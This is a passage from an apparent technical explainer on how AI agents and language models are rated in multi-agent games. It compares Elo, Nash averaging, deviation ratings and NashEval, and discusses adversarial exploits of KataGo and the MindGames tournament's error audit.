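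Soft Condorcet Optimization is most useful when many pairs of agents have never met. Lanctot and colleagues simulated four-player games among 20 agents with known skill. When at least 59% of pairs had never shared a game, it came closest to the true ranking. Elo did about as well when the simulation chose opponents at random, but worse when the simulation matched agents of similar skill, as online game sites do.

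Soft Condorcet Optimization was also tested on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, played by 52,958 people. Rankings learned from some of the games were used to predict the finishing orders in the rest. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would get 10.5 pairs wrong on average. Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 wrong and its variant 8.05, against 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland, a rule that counts head-to-head victories. Copeland had clearly beaten Elo in the 2023 tests on the same data. The choice of rule makes a small difference here, and all of these rankings predict individual games poorly.

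### Equilibrium ratings for games with many players

Voting rules discard the size of each win. For games with more than two players, the alternative is to extend the idea behind Nash averaging, using a kind of equilibrium that is easier to compute. Suppose an organiser draws whole line-ups from a published probability distribution. Before each draw, the person responsible for each slot can either accept the agent drawn for it or insist on a particular one. If nobody can gain by insisting, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Such equilibria always exist, and linear programming can find them.

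In 2022, Marris and colleagues proposed rating an agent by its average result in the equilibrium line-ups that include it. In two-player games with opposed interests, this payoff rating gives the same numbers as Nash averaging if both use the same equilibrium. But an agent with zero probability in the equilibrium has no defined rating. If one agent beats all the others, it may be the only one with a rating. One remedy is to choose a slightly looser equilibrium that gives every agent some probability.

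Payoff ratings also may not be clone invariant, meaning that adding a copy of an agent can change them. When there are many equilibria, the evaluator picks the maximum-entropy one, which spreads probability most evenly over line-ups, and a copy can change that spread. Game Arena's Werewolf ratings also use a maximum-entropy equilibrium with three choosers, so they may not be clone invariant either.

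The 2025 paper on deviation ratings solves this problem by rating an agent according to what someone would gain by insisting on it:

$$r_i(\pi) = \sum_l \sigma(l)\,\big[R_i(\mu[l_{i\to\pi}]) - R_i(\mu[l])\big]$$

Here σ(l) is the probability of line-up l, and $l_{i\to\pi}$ is the same line-up with π in slot i. In an equilibrium, no player gains by insisting on one agent instead of following the draw from σ, so the ratings are never above zero. Insisting on an agent with a rating near zero is almost as good as following the draw.

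Many distributions are equilibria, so the method needs a way to choose the gains:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the agents that have this largest gain.
3. Minimise the largest gain among the remaining agents, without changing the fixed ratings.
4. Continue until every agent has a rating.

A copy of an agent adds a condition identical to an existing one, so it can't change any of these minima. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and are clone invariant for any number of players. They also prove that an agent that does at least as well as another in every line-up never gets a lower rating. No earlier method had clone invariance beyond two-player games with opposed interests. In those games, deviation ratings match Nash averaging up to a constant, so A, B and C still tie and the ratings can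 still jump. Each step requires solving one linear program, but its size grows with the number of line-ups, so the method still can't handle large games with many slots.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to language models on LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. They turned the scores into a game with three choosers. Two pick models and compete for the higher score, while the third picks a task and gains when the two models' scores are far apart, like the role chooser in Game Arena's Werewolf. On data from August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each stood out at a task, such as code generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elo ratings and plain averages nearly matched each other, and both gave the four models different ratings.

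The rule can also affect which models developers build next. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simulated example in which models that maximise their Elo ratings come to specialise in a few skills at the expense of others. In a related test, Marris and colleagues started with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly discarded the lowest-rated quarter and added new random ones. They measured how far the surviving strategies were from an equilibrium of the full game. In three-player Kuhn poker, selection by average result and by deviation rating both reduced this distance. In Sheriff, a bargaining game where the players' interests are only partly opposed, only selection by deviation rating did. Two small games are limited evidence, but the results match the theory, which predicts that deviation rating has an advantage when players aren't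 simply opponents.

### Different winners for different contexts

All of these rules combine results from different situations into one rating or one set of winners. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a task, and the agents with positive weight in that equilibrium are the winners for that context. Its method, NashEval, is for comparison records in which each judge saw only some of the agents.

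The method first uses a statistical model to estimate the payoff table for each context, correcting for which comparisons happened to be collected. It then trains a second model to predict the equilibrium weights directly from the context, which avoids solving a new game each time.

NashEval also limits the jumps that affect Nash averaging by penalizing concentrated weights, for example in proportion to the sum of their squares. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that a small error in the payoff table causes only a proportionally small change in the weights. But the method then loses clone invariance. A very strong penalty pushes the weights towards equal shares for all entrants, so two copies of an entrant would get two shares. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted the same trade-off for a similar way of smoothing the equilibrium.

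The tests measured exploitability, the most any opponent could gain against the chosen weights. For ten language models on 8,742 prompts, with three judges who disagreed with one another, NashEval's exploitability was 0.380. It was 0.395 for a Bradley-Terry model (the statistical model behind Elo) with the same kind of correction, and 0.423 for a single maximal lottery for all prompts. For five driving agents in 256 traffic settings, the values were 0.066, 0.099 and 0.105, in the same order.

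The gain on language models is small, and NashEval didn't identify the winners there reliably. It scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the true set of winners, compared with 0.71 for the driving agents. Ma and colleagues write that NashEval beat every competitor head to head, but in their results an uncorrected Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher on the language-model prompts. The case for separate winners is therefore stronger for the driving agents.

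### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Clone invariant? | A, B and C in the example | Players per match | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | No | A, B, C | Any number | Low; ratings change gradually |
| Elo | No | A, B, C | Two | Low; ratings change gradually |
| Nash averaging | Yes | Tie | Two, with opposed interests | High when a pairing is nearly even |
| α-Rank | No | Tie at large α | Any number | High when a pairing is nearly even and α is large |
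| Ranked pairs | Yes | A, B, C | Any number | High when results in a cycle are similarly decisive |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes, for the set of winners | Tie | Any number | High when a pairing is nearly even |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | No | A, B, C | Any number | Low in simulations with many missing pairs; high when two orders fit almost equally well |
| Payoff ratings | Not guaranteed | Tie | Any number | As Nash averaging in two-player games |
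| Deviation ratings | Yes | Tie | Any number | As Nash averaging in two-player games |
| NashEval | Not guaranteed | Depends on the context and the penalty | Any number, split into pairs | Limited by the penalty |

None of the clone-invariant rules is robust to noise in every case. An evaluator who uses one should therefore bootstrap the matches and check whether the same agents keep tying for first place. Mean win rate and Elo are less sensitive to noise, but an unbalanced pool of opponents still distorts them.

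### Do the ties hide real differences?

People usually consult a ranking to find out which agent is best, and they can't learn that when Nash averaging puts four agents in a tie for first. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) argue that such ties can also depend on very little of the data. When they rated eight Atari agents on 54 games, four agents tied for first and only four games had any weight. After they added human scores and an agent that acts at random, the human replaced one of the four tied agents, and three of the four games changed.

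Nash averaging's result for AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, is harder to defend. GPT-4 beat every other model on a majority of tasks. But Nash averaging gives more weight to tasks on which the agents do badly. It put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 wasn't first, and tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Marris and colleagues defend the ties in their 2022 paper, arguing that a rating should group agents that form a cycle because any order among them would be arbitrary. The 2025 paper adds that when several models are each best at something, separating them requires an assumption about which strengths matter. It also changes the game so that the task chooser looks for tasks that separate the models instead of the hardest ones, which removes the incentive to choose a task that every model fails.

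The defence works well for the four-agent example, because none of A, B and C is the single best agent when the opponent is unknown. It is less convincing when the evaluator knows how the agents will be used. A company that needs a model for databases has a reason to give web shopping little weight, but Nash averaging removes this choice, as Balduzzi and colleagues concede. Clone invariance for tasks has the same drawback, since an evaluator can't make a task count more by including it twice. When the opponents or tasks are known, a weighted average is better, and the evaluator should publish the weights.

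When the future opponents are unknown, an evaluator can test how much the ranking depends on the pool by duplicating each agent in turn and recalculating the ratings. This requires no new matches, because a copy has the same expected results as the original and should break even against it. In the four-agent example, either A or B can rank first by mean win rate, depending on which agent is duplicated, while D always ranks last.

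## Deciding whether a ranking should be reported at all

A ranking can pass every check so far and still not be worth reporting. Even if the slots are balanced, no cycle shows up, there are enough matches and duplicating an agent changes nothing, readers learn only who tends to finish above whom in this pool. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error among other agents, have raised several objections to relying on that alone, some easier to answer than others.

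### First place in a weak field

An agent can rank first because the other agents in the pool are weak. *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of programs learning the game of Nim, calls Elo a "champion measure", meaning it measures how consistently an agent beats its opponents. In this study, the opponents were other agents from the same training run. The rating generally rose during training, so later versions were beating earlier ones, but they could have done that while still playing Nim badly.

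An evaluator can answer this objection by tying the rating scale to something outside the pool of agents. Jones did this for Hex using the program MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set perfect play at zero, so an agent's rating shows how far it is from perfect play.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) warns, however, that matches against a perfect Connect Four solver give unreliable ratings for agents far below it. By the Elo formula, an agent 1,200 points below the solver scores about one point per thousand games, so a hundred games would hardly distinguish it from an agent 1,500 points below. The study therefore added weakened solvers whose moves are partly random, down to one that plays entirely at random, to cover the whole range of skill.

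Most games have no perfect player to rate agents against. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) instead rates new StarCraft II agents against a fixed set of reference agents whose ratings never change. This works until an agent wins or loses every game. Its rating is then infinite, and the researchers have to add new reference agents.

So the objection holds for ranks but only partly for ratings. When an anchor exists, the evaluator should publish the anchored rating along with the rank.

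### Unfamiliar partners and opponents

Agents that train together can learn to play well with one another but not with other agents. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* using cross-play, which mixes agents from separately trained populations. In an apple-harvesting game, they put one agent from population A among five from population B and recorded the A agent's reward. Larger training populations tended to show more varied behavior, but training with varied partners improved performance in only some of the four games. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent trained with varied partners will play well with unfamiliar ones.

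*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests agents in the same environment they trained in, but with a background population they have never met. Because the agents already know the environment, their results mainly reflect how they handle unfamiliar agents. The original version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 such scenarios.

The choice of unfamiliar opponents can affect the result. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) needed opponents for simulated two-against-two soccer, which had no standard programs or human records. They played a million matches among ten trained teams and used Nash averaging to pick three, A, B and C, as evaluators. A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. These figures include draws, so they aren't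 enough to prove a cycle, but Liu and colleagues also compared goal differences and concluded that the three teams were non-transitive. Testing a new team against only one of them could therefore give a misleading result.

There is some evidence that rankings stay stable when new agents join. When 16 language models joined Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues compared the old and new orders of the 15 models that had not changed. The rank correlation was 0.962, meaning that two of the 105 pairs swapped order, and no model moved more than one position. The order was stable partly because the new ranking still included the 15 models' 28,573 earlier games. The new models also came from the same four companies as the existing ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a ranking will hold when similar models are added than when the models are paired with people.

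### A novice that beats a champion

The hardest objection to answer is that a top-ranked agent may lose to a weak one built specifically to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network while choosing its moves.

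Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. When the researchers forbade such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The table gives the second adversary's results against ordinary KataGo. A visit is one step of the search KataGo runs before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

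| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and when the researchers let the public play it online for a month, it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

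This would hardly affect a ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that KataGo plays 19 ordinary opponents who fit one order, beating each of them 99% of the time, and also plays the adversary, which loses to all 19. KataGo's mean win rate falls from 99% to 94%, but it still comes first and the adversary last. Even strict total grading doesn't reveal the problem, because only 19 of the 1,330 triples form cycles and STG is 0.986.

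An agent's rank still describes its prospects well if it will never face such an opponent, and such opponents may be rare. This one needed about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, as well as access to its network. But once someone has found the trick, others may be able to use it without those resources. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

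The same problem occurs outside Go. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied the digital card game Legends of Code and Magic, where a new agent that searches before it moves won 50.5% of its games against the champion program, ByteRL. Those games alone would rank the two about equal. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of both. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the searching agent. The comparison isn't exact, because the search settings in the attack differed from those in the head-to-head games, but a second version of the searching agent also lost to attackers less often than ByteRL did, at 69.3%.

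*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the highest-Elo agents from several training methods for the video game Street Fighter and trained a new opponent against each. Against the agent from league training, which uses a pool of rivals, the new opponent succeeded 94% of the time. A high rating was still some evidence of robustness, since almost all of these agents were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode.

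### What the later Go defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

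Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | KataGo's search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| Same network, different adversary | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
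| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| Same network, different adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| A different type of neural network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the others used variations on the ring. The defences did make attacks require more compute, and some attacks were fragile. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

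An evaluator learns little from seeing a program beat a known adversary, since the defended programs nearly always did so. Training a new adversary and reporting how much computing power that took is more informative, and Tseng and colleagues propose this as one of their definitions of robustness. By that measure the nine rounds of defence look weak, because the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat.

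### A consistent order of the wrong ability

A test is valid if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. A payoff table cannot establish that a test is valid. If agents played a negotiation game under a very tight time limit, the fastest agent might beat the second fastest, and so on down the ranking, with an STG of 1 and tiny margins of error. The ranking would be reliable, but it would measure speed rather than negotiating ability.

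Illegal moves can cause the same problem in games between language models. Suppose A never makes one, while B makes one in 40% of its games and forfeits them. In the remaining games B is the better player and wins 60%. A's overall win rate is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

so A ranks above B, and playing more games only makes that result more certain. B would lose first place even if it forfeited only slightly more than one game in six.

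The ranking is a fair guide to which agent to use, since following the rules is part of playing well and nobody wants to deploy an agent that forfeits 40% of the time. But it doesn't support claims about strategy or social reasoning.

### The MindGames audit

*MINDGAMES* (2026), a May report by competition organisers and entrants, examines how much this happened in a tournament at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The tournament drew 944 agents from 76 teams, and the published record covers 29,571 games. Teams could keep improving their agents during an open stage. For the final stage, the organisers froze the entries and reset the ratings.

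Agents played four text games. Two were the troop-dividing game Colonel Blotto and a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which three players could talk before each decision. Codenames sets two pairs against each other, with one partner giving one-word clues to the other. Secret Mafia is a six-player relative of Werewolf. The share of games with at least one error varied enormously:

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with an error, open stage | Games with an error, final stage | Treatment of invalid moves |
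|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 16.5% | 8.5% | One retry, then a forfeit |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | 0% | The game substitutes "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 879 | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 77.9% | 50.3% | One retry; the game corrects some errors |

The prisoner's dilemma shows zero failures partly because the software replaced invalid moves instead of recording them as failures. In Colonel Blotto, errors were rare among the top three agents, where they mattered most. Those agents caused no errors in 446 games and met opponents' errors in only six.

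In Codenames and Secret Mafia, the leading agents seldom failed themselves but constantly met opponents who did. These are the top three in each game among the smaller models, which could have at most 9 billion parameters:

| Game | Agent | Games | Games without errors | Games with own error | Games with an opponent's error | Games ended by an opponent's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codenames | In2AI | 69 | 31 | 4 | 34 | 34 |
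| Codenames | STARS | 69 | 28 | 17 | 24 | 24 |
| Codenames | RLGaming | 69 | 27 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Secret Mafia | RLGaming | 130 | 1 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Secret Mafia | Tungsten | 132 | 1 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Secret Mafia | Odyssean | 106 | 1 | 0 | 105 | 46 |

Secret Mafia games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, so many of them ended before agents had much to deduce. *MINDGAMES* concludes that high rank in this game partly reflected surviving other agents' errors, and that the ranking is better read as a measure of robustness than of social deduction.

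The evidence for that conclusion is strong but indirect. With one error-free game per leading agent, nobody can work out how the agents would have ranked without errors. The organisers call Codenames an intermediate case, but it differs less from Secret Mafia than they suggest. Opponents' errors ended between 35% and 52% of the leading agents' games in Codenames, compared with 43% to 48% in Secret Mafia. The main difference is that Secret Mafia's remaining games also contained errors, while Codenames has about 30 error-free games per agent, enough for a rough check.

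The choice of score also mattered. The organisers ranked agents by TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and can handle matches with more than two players. They compared it with cumulative reward, the sum of an agent's results over all its games. In Secret Mafia, the smaller models had good TrueSkill ratings but total rewards near zero, while the unrestricted models had lower ratings and higher rewards, so switching scores could reverse their order.

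Not all of this disagreement is alarming. An agent that plays equally good opponents wins about as often as it loses, so its total reward stays near zero however skilled it is. The two groups of models also faced different pools of opponents. In the other three games, the agents' TrueSkill ratings spanned about 50 points, while their rewards ranged from about −120 to at least 150. That is only a difference in units unless the two measures also rank the agents in a different order.

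*MINDGAMES* proposes a warning sign that other organisers can use. If more than about 30% of games contain errors, and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length, the ranking should be read as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures. These thresholds are rules of thumb from one competition. The paper also advises organisers to separate error-free games from the rest and to publish how often each agent forfeited and how often its opponents did, which is sound advice whatever the thresholds.

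For future entrants, the organisers froze a reference pool of highly ranked agents, chosen partly for making few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them, in balanced roles, and the reference agents' ratings stay fixed. This removes much of the luck of meeting opponents that crash. However, a developer could train an agent to beat only these few opponents, because the pool is frozen and public, which is what Wang and colleagues needed to train their adversary.

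### Publishing the payoff table and the worst loss

The simplest addition to a ranking is the payoff table it was computed from. Readers can then look for cycles, drop opponents they will never face, or apply another rating rule. The table becomes unwieldy as the pool grows, since 39 models have 741 pairings in every game, but it can go in a data file. It should include forfeit counts, because a win rate doesn't separate wins by forfeit from other wins.

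For readers who want something shorter, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, propose two numbers per agent. Their population consists of 43 programs, mostly from competitions held around 2000, and some are deliberately poor. A match lasts 1,000 throws, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If G(i, j) is agent i's expected total against program j, then

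$$\text{population return}_i = \frac{1}{43}\sum_j G(i,j), \qquad \text{worst loss}_i = \max_j G(j,i)$$

The paper calls the worst loss "within-population exploitability" and subtracts it from the return to get a combined score:

| Agent | Population return | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained against the population | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
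| Shofar | 152.0 | 16.9 | 135.1 |
| Phasenbott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always Rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither return nor exploitability is enough alone. Random play can't lose in expectation (its exploitability of 9.3 is probably noise from taking the largest of many estimates), but it never takes advantage of a bad opponent either. Phasenbott does, and its return is 80 points higher than Shofar's, but one program in the population beats it heavily. Subtracting exploitability from return gives the two equal weight, which Lanctot and colleagues accept is arbitrary, so an evaluator should publish both numbers.

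In the four-agent example, A is ahead on both numbers. It has the highest mean win rate, 63%, and its worst result is a 40% win rate against C, while B and C each have an opponent they beat only 30% of the time. The cycle remains, but someone who must choose one agent to face unknown opponents from that pool has a reason to choose A.

The worst loss covers only opponents in the population. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each of the 43 programs, the best attacker won by 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent in the population. KataGo would have had an almost perfect worst loss in a population of ordinary Go players. When an agent's robustness matters a lot, the evaluator also needs a trained attacker.

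### Profiles by game

A single rank over several games also hides what each agent is good at. Plomecka and colleagues describe an early Game Arena release in which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same combined rating, at 247.0 and 243.3. Claude Opus 5 won their direct contests in all the board games except chess, while GPT-5.6 Sol won at bargaining and at poker, where it took 118 games to 82.

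The framework turns such differences into a profile of six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Fifteen researchers rated how much each game demands each skill, from 0 to 5. A model's score for a skill is its expected winning margin averaged across games and opponents, with more weight given to games that demand more of that skill.

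The results by game are solid evidence, but the skill labels are weaker. Some games had only three raters. Each skill's scale runs from the worst model in the pool to the best, which can make a small difference look large. The method also assumes that a model wins a game by using the skills the raters had in mind. A model that wins at poker by calculating odds still gets credit for social reasoning, so the profile still has the validity problem it might seem to solve. A plain table of ratings by game avoids that assumption.

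### What rankings do well

Rankings remain popular because anyone can read one, and an order is close to what a person choosing a single model needs. They are also cheaper than the alternatives. Game Arena spent $1.44 million on model calls to rank 39 models, while giving every scheduled pair its full quota of games would have cost $3.81 million. The saving came from playing fewer games, so an evaluator who wants every cell of the payoff table to be precise can't save as much. Testing for exploitability costs even more, because every agent needs its own attacker. Training the attacker that beat KataGo took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor.

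In some cases the choice of method also makes little difference. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated their ranking using six other ways of combining the games, and the rank correlations with the original were between 0.916 and 0.946. About 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five every time. Gemini 4 Carbon led by 63 points and scored at or near the top in all six skills, so its first place is a fair summary of its results. Lanctot and colleagues tested Elo against known orders and found it dependable.

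Agreement between ranking methods can't show that a ranking is valid, because the methods all use the same match results. If opponents' forfeits had decided most of the games, six formulas would agree just as well on which agents forfeited least. An evaluator should read a sample of matches and count how they ended before comparing formulas. For Secret Mafia, that count was reason enough not to publish the order as a ranking of social deduction, though the order could have been published as a ranking of which agents kept working when others broke down.
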